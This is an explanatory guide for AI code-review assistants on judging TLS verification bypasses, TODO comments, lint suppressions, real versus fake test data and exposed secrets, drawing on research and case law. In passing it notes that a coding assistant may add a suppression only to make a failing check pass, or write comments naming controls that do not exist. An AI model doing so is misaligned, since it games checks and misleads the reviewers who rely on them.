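A Go program can set `InsecureSkipVerify` to `true` and still verify the server. Go then skips its own check but calls any function the developer has assigned to `VerifyConnection` or `VerifyPeerCertificate`. If the function returns an error, Go ends the connection.

Go's developers have recommended this pattern themselves. According to the Go issue *crypto/tls*, they closed several proposals for new TLS options because users could get the same result by combining `InsecureSkipVerify` with `VerifyPeerCertificate`. Valsorda, a Go developer, added an example and listed five issues in which the project had directed users to something similar. Another change, *crypto/tls* (Valsorda, 2020), relaxed the documentation of `InsecureSkipVerify` itself.

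The present example uses `VerifyConnection`. Go (2014) keeps it in `example_test.go`, a file of examples for the TLS package, and describes it as roughly equivalent to the normal check. A payment client modelled on it could look like this:

```go
cfg := &tls.Config{
	InsecureSkipVerify: true,
	VerifyConnection: func(state tls.ConnectionState) error {
		chain := state.PeerCertificates
		extra := x509.NewCertPool()
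		for _, c := range chain[1:] {
			extra.AddCert(c)
		}
		_, err := chain[0].Verify(x509.VerifyOptions{
			DNSName:       state.ServerName,
			Intermediates: extra,
		})
		return err
	},
}
```

The server sends its own certificate first, followed by any intermediate certificates. The function collects the intermediates in `extra` and calls `Verify` on the server's certificate. If an attacker presents a certificate he signed himself, `Verify` finds no path to a trusted authority and returns an error. If he presents a valid certificate for his own domain, `Verify` finds a path but still returns an error because the name doesn't match `DNSName`. The client rejects him both times, but a text search for `InsecureSkipVerify: true` would match this client as well as one that accepts any certificate.

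To confirm that a replacement like this is sound, the assistant has to read the whole function and some of the code around it.

- **The returned error.** The function must return the error from `Verify`. If it writes the error to a log and returns `nil`, it accepts every server.
- **The trusted authorities.** With no `Roots` field, as here, `Verify` uses the authorities that the operating system trusts. If the developer supplies a list, the assistant should find out what goes into it. A list made from the certificates the server has just sent would approve any server.
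- **The host name.** `Verify` skips the name check when `DNSName` is empty. Go leaves `ServerName` empty when a program connects to a bare IP address, because TLS clients don't send IP addresses as server names. The client above would then accept a trusted authority's certificate for any host, so a program that connects by IP address needs to supply the expected name or address itself.
- **Later checks.** Go's example file notes that `VerifiedChains`, the list of certificate paths that the normal check has approved, is nil when the normal check doesn't run. If other code loops over that list looking for a problem, it finds nothing to inspect and may approve the connection.

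`VerifyPeerCertificate` needs more care. Go passes it the certificates as raw bytes but doesn't pass the host name, so a developer can easily write a function that checks the signatures and forgets to check the host name. TLS also lets a client resume an earlier session without a new exchange of certificates. Go calls `VerifyConnection` on resumed connections but not `VerifyPeerCertificate`. Go's *tls* (2026), the package's documentation, warns that when a server chooses a configuration for each client, a session that began under one configuration may resume under another and bypass the second one's `VerifyPeerCertificate`. On the client side, the assistant should check whether a strict and a lax configuration share stored sessions.

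It also helps to ask why the developer replaced Go's standard check. A developer who only wants to trust a different authority can list it in `RootCAs` and leave verification on, as Go's example file also shows. Replacing the check makes more sense when the standard options don't fit, for example when certificates name an internal service rather than a host. A replacement that only repeats what Go does by default may be harmless, but it leaves the developer with security code to maintain for no benefit.

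### What developers gave as reasons

For the best-known interviews on this question, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2013), in *Rethinking SSL Development in an Appified World*, contacted 78 developers whose phone apps had faulty certificate checks. (SSL is the older name for TLS.) Thirty-nine replied and 14 agreed to an interview. Many of those who declined cited constraints from their legal departments.

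Five of the 14 had deliberately turned off the check during development because their test servers used self-signed certificates. Some had written code that accepted every certificate, and others had copied it from forums. All five then forgot to remove the code before release, so their customers received apps with the check disabled by accident.

Other developers had intended the setting for production. One used a self-signed certificate because it was free. He said the forum where he found his code had told him only that the code made such certificates work. Another team's client had a certificate from an authority that Android didn't trust by default. A third team usually built large server systems and, for one of its first mobile apps, used the first working solution it found online.

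Fahl and colleagues also searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, for phrases such as "android trust all certificates" and read the threads. Most answers explained how to turn off the checks without mentioning the danger. These threads had more than 30,000 views, while the few threads on pinning, a stricter check in which an app accepts only particular certificates or keys, had fewer than 600. View counts don't measure how many readers used the code, but several interviewees described using it.

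The interviews don't show how common each of the four explanations is. The researchers chose only developers whose apps were vulnerable, which left out anyone with a sound replacement check, and the 14 who agreed to talk may differ from the 64 who didn't. Some of the reasons are also out of date. Certificates cost money in 2013, but Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has since made them free for public websites. Free certificates don't help much with a test server on a laptop, and the makers of today's static analysers still give testing as the usual reason for the setting.

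### Deliberate but uninformed, or no longer wanted

Nearly all the developers in these interviews had added the code deliberately, to get a connection working, but fewer understood what they had given up. Of the five with test servers, two still saw no problem after the researchers had explained it. One said he had connected his phone through his laptop and watched the traffic with Wireshark, a program that displays network data. He saw only encrypted data and concluded that the app was safe.

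His experiment checked whether an eavesdropper could read the traffic, but not whether an impostor could pose as the server. He already knew that he had disabled certificate verification, so he needed an assistant to explain the consequence, which is that the app would set up an encrypted connection with any server that answered, including an impostor's.

A developer may know about a setting, defend it and have tried to make it safer without understanding the attack it allows. Another team responded to the researchers by adding a host name check while still accepting any self-signed certificate. An attacker can put any name in a self-signed certificate, so the new check gave no protection. The makers of a banking app needed two attempts to fix it, even with code the researchers had sent them.

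Even if someone knowingly disabled TLS verification, it may stay disabled after the reason is gone. For example, an engineer might turn it off because a certificate expired, then renew the certificate and leave verification off. A comment beside the setting would only show what she intended when she wrote it.

An agent with network access can sometimes find out whether the reason for disabling verification still exists. It can open a TLS connection to the same server with verification on, using the program's list of trusted authorities, and send no data. If the connection succeeds, the certificate problem has probably gone and the agent can propose deleting the setting. If it fails, the error usually shows what needs to be repaired. The agent should run the test from the network where the program runs, because a company proxy or an internal address can make the result different elsewhere.

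When a tool lets users disable TLS verification, the intentions of both the tool's author and the person using the option matter. The shop's inspection tool has an `--insecure` flag that its author deliberately offered for occasional use. If a colleague later adds the flag to a script that sends real orders every night, customers are exposed even though the tool's source code hasn't changed. CodeQL's test of names covers only the author's choice. The assistant has to look at the script and its history, or ask, to find out whether the colleague's choice was deliberate.

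## How much should TODO comments and silenced warnings count?

Developers sometimes record their intent next to an insecure setting, either in a TODO comment that promises a repair or in a suppression, which is a comment or setting that stops a static analyser from reporting a given warning. Either one suggests that somebody noticed a problem near that line, but it isn't good evidence that the line is safe. An assistant that treats it as permission to skip the line will miss real flaws.

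### What each marker proves

A TODO comment in the payment client might look like this:

```python
# TODO: turn verification back on before launch
requests.post(url, json=order, headers=auth, verify=False)
```

Whoever wrote the comment knew that verification was off and thought it should be on, and the code apparently hadn't launched yet. An agent can check whether it has launched since by comparing the comment's commit date with the date of the first release. FIXME means much the same as TODO, perhaps with more emphasis that the code is already wrong. A vague comment like `# FIXME: clean this up` may only be about code layout.

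A bare suppression gives less information. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, ignores its own findings on a line marked `# nosec`:

```python
requests.post(url, json=order, headers=auth, verify=False)  # nosec
```

Without the comment, Bandit would report both the disabled certificate check (B501) and the missing timeout (B113), which could leave the program waiting forever for a reply. The bare `# nosec` silences both warnings, so the developer may have been thinking only of the timeout. `# nosec B501` removes that doubt because it names the certificate rule.

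In Go, `//nolint:gosec` tells golangci-lint, a program that runs many Go analysers, to ignore warnings from the security analyser gosec:

```go
TLSClientConfig: &tls.Config{InsecureSkipVerify: true}, //nolint:gosec
```

This suppression comment names the analyser but not the rule. If a developer puts it above a function, it covers the whole function, including any code added later.

Some tools have a place for a written reason. SpotBugs, a Java analyser, accepts one in the `justification` field of its suppression annotation:

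```java
@SuppressFBWarnings(value = "WEAK_HOSTNAME_VERIFIER",
    justification = "Test server has a self-signed certificate")
```

The reason may be wrong or out of date, but the assistant can now check it against the code, for example by finding out which server the program connects to.

A developer who writes a TODO about a flaw usually agrees with the warning, while one who suppresses the warning usually thinks it is mistaken or not worth acting on. That developer may still misunderstand the attack, as did some of the app developers Fahl and colleagues interviewed. A coding assistant may also have added the suppression to get a failing check to pass, without anyone considering the warning.

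### How long admitted shortcuts last

Researchers call comments like the TODO above self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcuts that developers acknowledge in writing and that will need more work later. In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024) searched 8,812 admissions from open-source projects for security keywords and read the 546 matches. They found 201 that pointed to a possible security weakness, mostly in issue reports. Only 29 came from the 4,071 code comments in the set, and only one of the 201 concerned certificate validation. The search would have missed admissions without those keywords, but comments admitting a security weakness still seem rare enough that an assistant can infer almost nothing from a missing TODO beside `verify=False`.

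The researchers also surveyed 222 open-source developers, of whom 199 had left such notes. Many said they wanted to help colleagues find and repair weak code, and some wanted to remind themselves. Half of the respondents tended to agree that the notes could create risks, mainly because attackers can read them too. Developers have little reason to admit to a flaw that isn't there, so an assistant can usually assume that a specific admission was true when it was written.

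Knowing which flaw a comment refers to is harder. For *Reading Between the Code Lines* (Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues, 2026), a later study of C and C++ code, two researchers with security experience separately judged 361 candidate comments. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After discussion, they accepted 135 comments as security-related. Three static analysers together flagged the code beside 114 of these, but the weakness a tool reported was closely related to the one in the comment in only about 6% of the pairs the researchers compared.

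So a TODO about security may have nothing to do with the warning next to it. The figures depend heavily on the choice of tools, because one of the three produced 113 of the 114 hits and another produced none. The comments also pointed to 21 cases that every tool missed. One comment was a reminder to check whether a user had decided to "allow or deny SSL certificates with errors", a choice the user makes while the program runs.

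According to *Wait For It* (2019), earlier work by da Silva Maldonado and colleagues found that developers removed most comments admitting problems in the code, often their own, after a median of 18 to 172 days. Another study it describes found that a fix took over 1,000 commits on average.

Scientific software looks worse. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, Melin, Eisty and colleagues (2026) examined nine large projects and found that developers had removed an average of 38% of the comments (range 15% to 59%). Removing a comment doesn't prove that the problem was fixed, because developers can delete it without changing the code.

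So many comments may remain partly because nobody is responsible for them. A team lead interviewed for *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry* (2022) managed only the debt recorded in issues, and said, "I don't manage technical debt in code comments and commits at all". An issue number in a TODO is therefore useful, because an assistant with access to the tracker can check whether anyone is working on the repair. A stated condition also helps. If the comment reads "remove when the staging server has a proper certificate", an agent can check whether the server now has one.

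A TODO from last week makes a planned repair believable, while one from three years ago suggests that the plan failed.

### When the comment itself counts as a weakness

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of software flaw. Its entry for these comments is *CWE-546*, "Suspicious Comment". The entry covers comments that suggest bugs, missing functions or weaknesses, and lists BUG, HACK, FIXME, LATER and TODO as typical words. In its Java example, a program checks whether `user` is null, but the block that should handle this case contains only a TODO, so the program continues without a user.

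MITRE classes the weakness as indirect, meaning it may make security flaws easier to introduce or harder to detect, and advises developers to remove such comments before deployment. That is reasonable once somebody has fixed the code or moved the note to an issue tracker. If a developer only deletes the TODO from the payment client, customers are as exposed as before and the next reader loses a useful clue. An assistant should report the disabled check itself as CWE-295 (improper certificate validation) and mention the comment as evidence that the author wanted it fixed.

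### What developers silence, and why

The most detailed evidence on suppressions comes from Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*. They studied 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, a general-purpose analyser, and found 7,357 suppressions in 6.7 million lines of code, or about one for every six files. Fourteen projects had none and one had 3,200. Over a third of the suppressions concerned naming and other conventions, and only 39, or 0.5%, concerned security. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers treat suppressions in general than of why they write `# nosec`.

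The researchers traced when developers added and removed each suppression in ten of the projects, covering up to 1,000 commits per project. The total in a project generally rose. Many suppressions lasted less than a year, but some stayed for more than eight. The number sometimes jumped when developers worked through a backlog of warnings, and one project gained 55 in a single commit. An assistant that finds such a commit should read the commit message, because the developers may have considered each warning or may only have wanted the build to pass.

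Hu and colleagues then used Pylint to list the warnings each suppression was hiding. Of the 1,873 suppressions in the newest versions of the ten projects, 952 (50.8%) hid nothing. Some had been left behind after a developer fixed the code, and others used an old name for a rule that Pylint's developers had since renamed. A suppression can remain after the problem is fixed, so an assistant shouldn't report a flaw merely because it finds a suppression.

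Old suppressions can also hide new problems. The researchers found 59 that later covered more warnings than before, at least 184 in all. One comment at the top of a test file hid three warnings at first and 56 more later, some of them over a thousand lines further down. In 36 of the 59 cases, the extra warnings came from an edit by someone other than the person who added the suppression.

The same thing can happen on a single line. Suppose a developer adds a bare `# nosec` to the order line because of the missing timeout, and months later a colleague adds `verify=False`. Bandit doesn't report it, and perhaps neither of them considers the certificate check. An agent can detect this by checking the commit history to see which came first. If the suppression is older than the insecure setting, it is not evidence that anyone accepted the setting.

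Hu and colleagues studied why developers suppress warnings, using commits, replies from 11 developers, and reports by students who had to justify each warning they left unfixed in Java and JavaScript projects. False positives, where the analyser was wrong, made up 34.4% of the reasons. Another 26.8% were decisions to ignore a correct warning, and 21.1% came from a poorly configured analyser. The student projects affect these totals a lot. In the Python projects, 100 of 206 suppressed warnings were correct but deliberately ignored, and 63 were false positives. Most of the 100 concerned coding conventions, where ignoring the tool does little harm.

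An earlier study, *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023), found far fewer false positives. It searched 1,425 Java projects that used SpotBugs or its predecessor FindBugs. It then sampled 368 suppressions from configuration files and 340 from annotations in the code, and worked out the likely reason for each.

| Likely reason | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
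| The tool misidentified the code | 5% | 4% |
| The warning was correct, but the developer put off the work | 27% | 34% |
| The tool matched the pattern, but its assumptions didn't fit or the fix wasn't worth it | 40% | 34% |
| The code was for testing or benchmarking | 7% | 16% |
| The code was outside the analysis, such as generated files | 21% | 11% |

The gap between 34% and 5% may come partly from different definitions, since Liargkovas and colleagues counted a tool's wrong assumptions separately from its false positives. They also inferred the reasons from the code, while Hu and colleagues often had the developers' or students' own explanations. Both studies found many suppressions of correct warnings. In the Java samples, roughly three in ten hid work the developer had put off.

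### Dropping silenced findings or keeping them

Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, publishes instructions for AI review of its code. Its *avoiding-false-positives* tells the model to drop a finding if developers have "explicitly silenced" it with a lint-ignore comment, a pragma (an instruction to a tool) or a documented exception.

There is a good case for this rule. A developer who has already considered a warning will be annoyed to see it again in every review, and may start ignoring the reviewer. The developer may also know about a protection that the model can't see. Bitwarden's instructions are for reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a program), where a few relevant comments are more useful than a full audit.

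The rule is weak because it gives the same weight to a considered decision and to a bare `# nosec` typed in a hurry. It also combines badly with two of Bitwarden's other criteria. The model must drop findings in code that the pull request didn't change, so the rule on silenced findings matters only for new or modified code, where a suppression is also most likely to be new. In 17 of the 23 commits that Hu and colleagues inspected, developers had added suppressions together with new code. The model must also leave out anything a linter (a static analyser for routine mistakes) would catch. If a pull request adds both `verify=False` and `# nosec`, the model drops the finding and Bandit doesn't report it either, so the shop gets no warning unless a human reviewer notices the line.

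The opposite policy is to keep silenced findings, usually at a lower priority, until something in the code refutes them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) compares 12 open-source security tools built on language models, some of which don't treat developers' comments as reliable. OpenAI's Codex Security drops a finding only when evidence in the source contradicts it, so a comment that calls the code safe isn't enough. Capital One's VulnHunter has a separate step for questioning comments before it dismisses a finding.

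The security company Trail of Bits gives a more graduated rule in its review instructions for Rust. Rust programmers use `unsafe` blocks for operations that the compiler can't guarantee are memory-safe, and often explain in a `// SAFETY:` comment why the block is sound. Under the instructions, the model lowers a finding by one severity level if the explanation holds, and leaves it unchanged if the explanation is wrong or a formality. Comments can sway language models, so this works only if the model tests the explanation.

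Keeping every silenced finding produces false alarms, but lowering the severity of all of them by default means missing real problems. A flaw in live code is just as dangerous when it is deliberate.

The Java annotations give a rough idea of the trade-off. Dropping all 340 findings would have lost 116 correct warnings that developers had only put off, while keeping them all would have repeated 224 that probably needed no action. Relatively few of the suppressions in the study were in the tools' security category, so the proportions for security warnings could be quite different. Missing a flaw in a payment client also does far more harm than repeating a remark about a variable name.

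It seems best to keep a security finding's severity and change how the assistant presents it. The assistant can leave out the explanation of what the setting does, acknowledge the suppression, and ask only about what is still unresolved. Long reports can put silenced findings in a separate list with a count. According to Evron, Cisco's ai-deep-sast lets developers hide findings with a `# nosemgrep` comment, and its reports don't show that anything is missing. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools show suppressed warnings again after a certain time, which would suit a warning that a developer meant to silence only briefly.

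### Four versions of one marker

The more specific a suppression is, the more an assistant can check. In the first three versions below, the marker follows the order line from the payment client.

| Marker | What it shows | How it should move the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| `# nosec` | Someone silenced Bandit on this line, for an unknown reason. | Slightly more likely to be deliberate. Severity stays the same. |
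| `# nosec B501` | Someone silenced the warning about certificate checks in particular. | Much more likely to be deliberate. Severity stays the same. |
| `# nosec B501  # sandbox uses a self-signed certificate` | The author had a reason, and thought the line connected to a sandbox (a provider's test system). | Almost certainly deliberate. Severity falls if the address and the data confirm the reason. |
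| Rule, reason, owner, expiry date and compensating control | Someone accepted the setting for a limited time and relied on another protection. | Severity falls if the protection works. Otherwise it stays the same. |

With the third version, the assistant should check where `url` comes from. If it can only be the sandbox's address and the order and key are fake, the comment is accurate and the finding is minor. If the live system sets `url` to the provider's real address, the reason in the comment no longer applies. The assistant should then give a full warning and point out the mismatch, because the author probably believes the line affects only the sandbox.

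The fourth version might look like this:

```python
# The proxy on this machine verifies the provider (deploy/proxy.yaml).
# Owner: payments team, PAY-212. Review by 2026-12-31.
requests.post("https://localhost:8443/orders", json=order,
              headers=auth, verify=False)  # nosec B501
```

The proxy is the compensating control, meaning the protection that replaces the one switched off. The assistant can see that the program connects only to its own machine, and can open `deploy/proxy.yaml` to check that the proxy verifies the payment provider's certificate. If it does, an attacker on the network gains nothing from `verify=False`, and the assistant should lower the severity sharply. If the proxy doesn't verify it either, customers are exposed and the comment gives the team false confidence. If the assistant can't open the file, it should keep the original severity and tell the developer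 that the risk depends on the proxy.

The owner and the date make the exception easier to manage, but they don't make the connection safer. The assistant can ask the owner about the exception, and once the date has passed it can raise the finding again without second-guessing the team, which set the deadline. A date in a comment doesn't trigger anything, so the team also needs an automatic check or a calendar reminder.

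A detailed comment may also reflect less thought than it seems to, because a coding assistant can write it in a second and can name an owner who never agreed or a proxy that doesn't exist. The issue number and the configuration file are useful because the reviewing assistant can look them up.

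## Is the exposed data real or made up?

An assistant can rate a flaw in a test as harmless only if the test's data is invented. Most tests use fixtures, meaning data that someone wrote or generated for testing, but a developer may copy a real customer's record instead while debugging. The path `tests/fixtures/customers.csv` then correctly indicates that the file is for testing but wrongly suggests that its data is invented.

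### Values that nobody can own

The best evidence that a value is fake is that nobody can own it. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999) reserved the endings `.test`, `.example`, `.invalid` and `.localhost`, and listed three ordinary domains for use in examples. Eastlake and Panitz worried that test programs would reach the public internet and that readers would turn documentation examples into working code. If such a program sends mail to `anna@example.com`, no stranger receives it.

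Telephone regulators also reserve numbers for use in drama. Ofcom's *Numbers for drama* lists UK numbers that the regulator won't give to telephone companies, because viewers might ring them. In North America, only 555-0100 to 555-0199 remain reserved as fictitious, according to *555 line numbers* from NANPA, which administers the region's telephone numbers. The internet standard RFC 5737 reserves three blocks of IP addresses for documentation.

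| Value | Safe to treat as invented | Easily mistaken for invented |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | example.com, example.net, example.org, anything ending in `.test` | test.com, which is an ordinary domain with an owner |
| UK telephone | 020 7946 0000 to 0999, 07700 900000 to 900999 | Other numbers that begin with 07700 |
| North American telephone | 555-0100 to 555-0199 | 555-1212, which is directory assistance |
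| IP address | 192.0.2.x, 198.51.100.x, 203.0.113.x | 10.x.x.x and 192.168.x.x, which live private networks use |
| Payment card | 4242 4242 4242 4242 and others on a provider's published list | Any other number with a valid check digit |

Payment providers publish test card numbers, which have to pass the same arithmetic check as real ones, or the shop's order form would reject them. The check, called the Luhn algorithm, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The total must be divisible by 10. For 4242 4242 4242 4242, the eight doubled fours give 64 and the eight twos give 16, which makes 80. A number that fails can't be a valid card, but a number that passes may still come from a generator that calculated the last digit.

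A reserved value is evidence that one field is made up, but the rest of the record may still be real. Live databases also contain reserved values, because some customers enter `test@example.com` to avoid marketing mail.

### Signs in the rest of the file

Faker, a popular Python library, generates fake names, addresses and telephone numbers. Its output can look like any other data file, but the repository may still contain the script that generated it. If the script sets a fixed seed (the starting value for the random choices), an agent can read the script, rerun it with the same version of Faker and compare the output with the exposed file. An exact match is close to proof that the data wasn't copied from customers. Faker's `email()` function now uses reserved example domains by default, but `free_email()` generates addresses at real webmail providers, so some of them may belong to real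 people.

Comic names and repeated values, such as the same street on every line, usually mean that a person typed the data or a simple loop produced it. The number of records is a weaker sign. Three records look typed, exactly 1,000 look generated, and 48,317 look like an export, but a load test can generate any number and a single record can describe a real person.

Real exports tend to be untidy because many people and programs have written to the database over the years. Customer numbers have gaps where staff deleted accounts. Phone numbers come in several formats, and "Siobhán" may appear as "SiobhÃ¡n" because one program misread another's character encoding. Staff notes are perhaps the best sign, because few people bother to invent them for test fixtures. However, a language model asked for realistic test data can produce all of this.

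### Six records compared

These six records are all invented, and so are the origins listed in the table after them. WEBMAIL stands for a real mail provider's domain, and MOBILE stands for a phone number that someone could call.

```
id,name,email,phone,joined,note
1,Test User,test@example.com,020 7946 0018,2026-01-01 00:00,
2,Amanda Ruiz,amanda.ruiz@WEBMAIL,MOBILE,2023-05-14 09:12,
3,Test Customer,test@example.com,MOBILE,2019-06-28 17:03,flat above bakery Mill Lane
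40117,Mickey Mouse,mm1984@WEBMAIL,MOBILE,2021-11-03 22:47,leave with no. 14
40118,Customer 40118,c40118@example.com,07700 900118,2020-02-19 18:05,ring first - dialysis Tues
40131,SiobhÃ¡n Daly,sdaly@WEBMAIL,MOBILE,2022-02-09 13:31,rang twice re refund
```

| Record | First impression | Stipulated origin | Who could come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made up | A developer typed it. | Nobody |
| 2 | Real | Faker invented it. | A stranger, if the address exists and the test sends mail |
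| 3 | Made up | A developer copied one customer to reproduce a bug, then changed the name and email. | That customer |
| 40117 | Made up | A customer gave a joke name when signing up. | That customer |
| 40118 | Generated | A script masked a copy of the live database. | That customer, because of the note |
| 40131 | Real | A language model wrote it on request. | Nobody, unless the address or number exists |

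An assistant that judged by the names alone would be right only about record 1. The sample is contrived, and in most fixture files the names are a decent guide. But mistaking real data for fake is worse than the reverse. Taking record 40131 for a real customer wastes a minute of the developer's time, while dismissing record 3 leaves a real person's telephone number and home location in a file that every contributor can read.

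Record 3 is the hardest to catch, because the developer has removed just the fields that people look at first. One clue is that a record is much more specific than its neighbours. Another is the commit that added it, which may refer to a customer's complaint.

In record 40118, the script masked the name, email and telephone number but not the free text. Masking can also fail in the columns it covers. Some scripts replace each email address with its hash, a code that is always the same for the same input. Anyone with a list of real addresses can hash them and look for matches, unless the script mixed in a secret value. Dates of birth and postcodes, which scripts often leave unchanged so that the tests still work, can identify a person in combination. If the repository has the masking script, an agent can compare the columns it changes with the columns in the file.

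### The Digi test database

The leading European case on real data in a test system is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's main internet and television providers, created a test database and copied into it the personal data of about a third of its private customers.

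Digi fixed the fault but didn't delete the copy. In September 2019, an "ethical hacker" told the company he had accessed the personal data of around 322,000 people, and sent one line of the test database as evidence. Digi fixed the vulnerability, deleted the database and reported the breach. Hungary's data protection authority fined it 100 million forints (around €248,000) for keeping identifiable data for nearly 18 months without a purpose. According to *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, the authority found that not deleting the database had directly allowed the breach.

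Digi challenged the decision, and a Budapest court asked the CJEU how to interpret two principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under the first, purpose limitation, a company may not use personal data in a way that is incompatible with the reason it collected the data. The CJEU held that this principle doesn't rule out copying customer data into a test database if the testing is compatible with the original purpose. It saw a specific link between the two in this case, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. It left the final assessment to the Hungarian court, including whether Digi had appropriate safeguards. The GDPR lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing details that identify people) as examples of such safeguards.

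The CJEU was stricter on storage limitation, the principle that a company may keep identifiable data only as long as it needs it. The court held that Digi could not keep the copy longer than the tests and repairs required. Digi argued that it had left the data there by oversight, but the court found this irrelevant to whether Digi had kept the data too long.

An assistant that finds real customer data in a test database therefore shouldn't say the company has broken the law, since the copy may be lawful while the tests last. It should point out that the data looks real and that the team needs a date for deleting it. The severity of a flaw in such a system depends on what the attacker does. Reading the copy harms customers as much as reading the original would, but altering it may have no effect on the live service. Test features can also end up in live systems. British Airways left a logging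 feature meant for testing switched on in its live system, and it recorded real card details.

### Passwords that look fake

A secret is a password, key or token that grants access, and it is real if some system accepts it. Static analysers usually start by checking what it looks like. GitHub's *Module PasswordHeuristics* documents a test in CodeQL's JavaScript library, `isDummyPassword`, that identifies passwords that look like deliberately weak ones the user should change. Another, `isDummyAuthHeader`, does the same for the login details in a web request. When CodeQL looks for passwords in configuration files, it skips any file that looks like a test, an example, an API specification or a dictionary.

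A user complained on GitHub's issue tracker that, even with these heuristics, the rule for hard-coded passwords in JavaScript often produced false alarms, many of them in test code. The user asked GitHub to list some dummy values in the rule's documentation, so that developers would know to write "sample", "example" or "fake". A maintainer called the request reasonable and proposed a fix.

Writing `fake` in a test is a good habit because it helps both human readers and the analyser. It is still only naming evidence, though, and a value that looks like a placeholder can be a real password. If a live database accepts the password `changeme`, the weak password makes the flaw worse, and a heuristic that filters out weak passwords will hide it. An assistant should therefore check what the password gives access to before treating it as harmless.

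In May 2025, GitHub (2025) disabled 12 CodeQL queries for hard-coded secrets across seven languages and told users to rely on its separate secret scanning service. GitHub said that the two tools often reported the same secret and that secret scanning was more accurate and found more. GitHub closed any open alerts from the old queries the next time CodeQL analyzed a repository. So a closed alert from that period doesn't show that anyone removed the secret, and a clean CodeQL result since then is no evidence that the code has no secrets.

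Secret scanners, too, can mistake made-up values for real ones. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) describes a tool that reported `sk_live_11111111111111` as a key for the payment company Stripe. The prefix was right, but a random process is unlikely to produce fourteen ones. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran three scanners over 292,527 lines from four open-source projects. One scanner reported ten secrets, all of them false. Six were copies of a template for a database address, with "username" and "password" where the real values would go. Three were passwords in doctests (examples in Python documentation that also run as tests), and one was a list of permitted characters. The other two reported six to seven times as many findings per line. The paper stresses that four projects are too few to give a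 general rate.

People can't always tell whether exposed data is real by reading the code either. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes testing OpenAI's tool for finding private data on CredData, a collection of code in which each possible credential is labeled true, false, or "unknown/other".

### How scanners check whether a key works

Some services design their keys so that scanners can recognise them. GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program* recommends a unique prefix, a highly random string and a 32-bit checksum, which is a short code calculated from the rest of the key. A scanner with the formula can recalculate the checksum offline. A randomly typed string has about one chance in four billion of passing. But a revoked key also passes, so the checksum can't show whether the key still works.

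To find that out, a scanner has to send the key to the service that issued it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, did this on a large scale when they searched the public pages of about ten million websites. They used TruffleHog, an open-source scanner, in two passes:

1. TruffleHog searched offline for strings in the right format and found about two million candidates for 14 services.
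2. It then used each candidate in a request that needs a login but changes nothing. For Amazon's cloud service, this was `GetCallerIdentity`, which returns the account number that belongs to the key.
3. The researchers counted a key as valid if the service returned a success code. They didn't inspect or store the rest of the reply.

Only 1,748 candidates, or 0.09%, were valid. The rate was this low mainly because about 98% of the candidates came from a search for GitHub tokens that matched any 40-character hexadecimal string. Matches are much more likely to be valid when the format is distinctive. Of the strings that looked like Stripe keys, 42% worked, and for the messaging service Telegram it was 85%. Most of the well-formed Stripe keys that failed had once been real, but their owners had revoked or replaced them.

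### Why an assistant shouldn't try the key

An agent that can run commands shouldn't test whether an exposed key is real by using it, even though a quick request would settle the question and reading can't. Using the key means logging in to somebody's account, and the user may have no right to permit that. The key could belong to a client, a former employer or the writer of a tutorial. It could also be a decoy that the security team planted to catch intruders, in which case using it would set off the alarm.

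An improvised check can also do damage. Demir and colleagues read TruffleHog's code before switching on its checks, to make sure that every request was harmless. At the Stripe address they used, `/v1/charges`, one type of request lists past charges and another creates a new charge. Even a correct request may print customers' payments into the chat, since an agent usually sees the whole reply.

The owner has a safer way to find out whether a secret is real. GitHub's *Introducing secret scanning validity checks for major cloud services* explains that an organisation's owners or a repository's administrators can turn on automatic checks, which send each secret to the company that issued it. Someone with authority over the repository then decides whether to run the checks, and the request has a known form.

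The owner of an exposed key should act whether or not it still works. If it works, the owner should revoke it. If it doesn't, GitHub's *About evaluating alerts* still tells the owner to make sure that nobody used it while it worked. GitHub has a third status for secrets it couldn't verify. These include most passwords for a company's own systems, because there is no outside issuer to ask.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* argues that teams rely too much on these checks. By its count, a team that deals only with verified secrets ignores 46% of the critical ones. About 10% of working secrets are low-impact, and tokens for sandboxes and test environments often give access to nothing important. GitGuardian sells software for ranking secrets by risk, and the ratings come from its own model, so the percentages deserve some caution. The argument holds without them because whether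 a key works and what it gives access to are separate questions.

### Should a key in a test file be reported?

Toolmakers disagree about whether to scan test files for secrets. Fluid Attacks' *Javascript Hardcoded Test Credentials* describes a rule that looks for credentials in test files, because someone may deploy them by accident or outsiders may be able to read the files. The rule skips common placeholders such as `test123`. GitGuardian's *Exclusion rules* suggests leaving test folders out of the scan, because the fake secrets in them shouldn't cause alerts. GitGuardian then sends no notification and creates no incident for anything in those folders. One of its suggested patterns, `**/*test*`, covers every file with "test" in its name, so it would also exclude `latest_prices.py`.

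The obvious way to settle this would be to count how many secrets in test files still work, but nobody seems to have published that figure. The closest figure is in GitGuardian's report. The company examined self-hosted GitLab servers, which store source code, and registries of Docker images (packaged programs) that their owners had left open to the internet by mistake. Packaged programs are generally closer to production than source code is.

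| Type of credential | Valid in GitLab code | Valid in Docker images |
|---|---|---|
| Code hosting | 2% | 40% |
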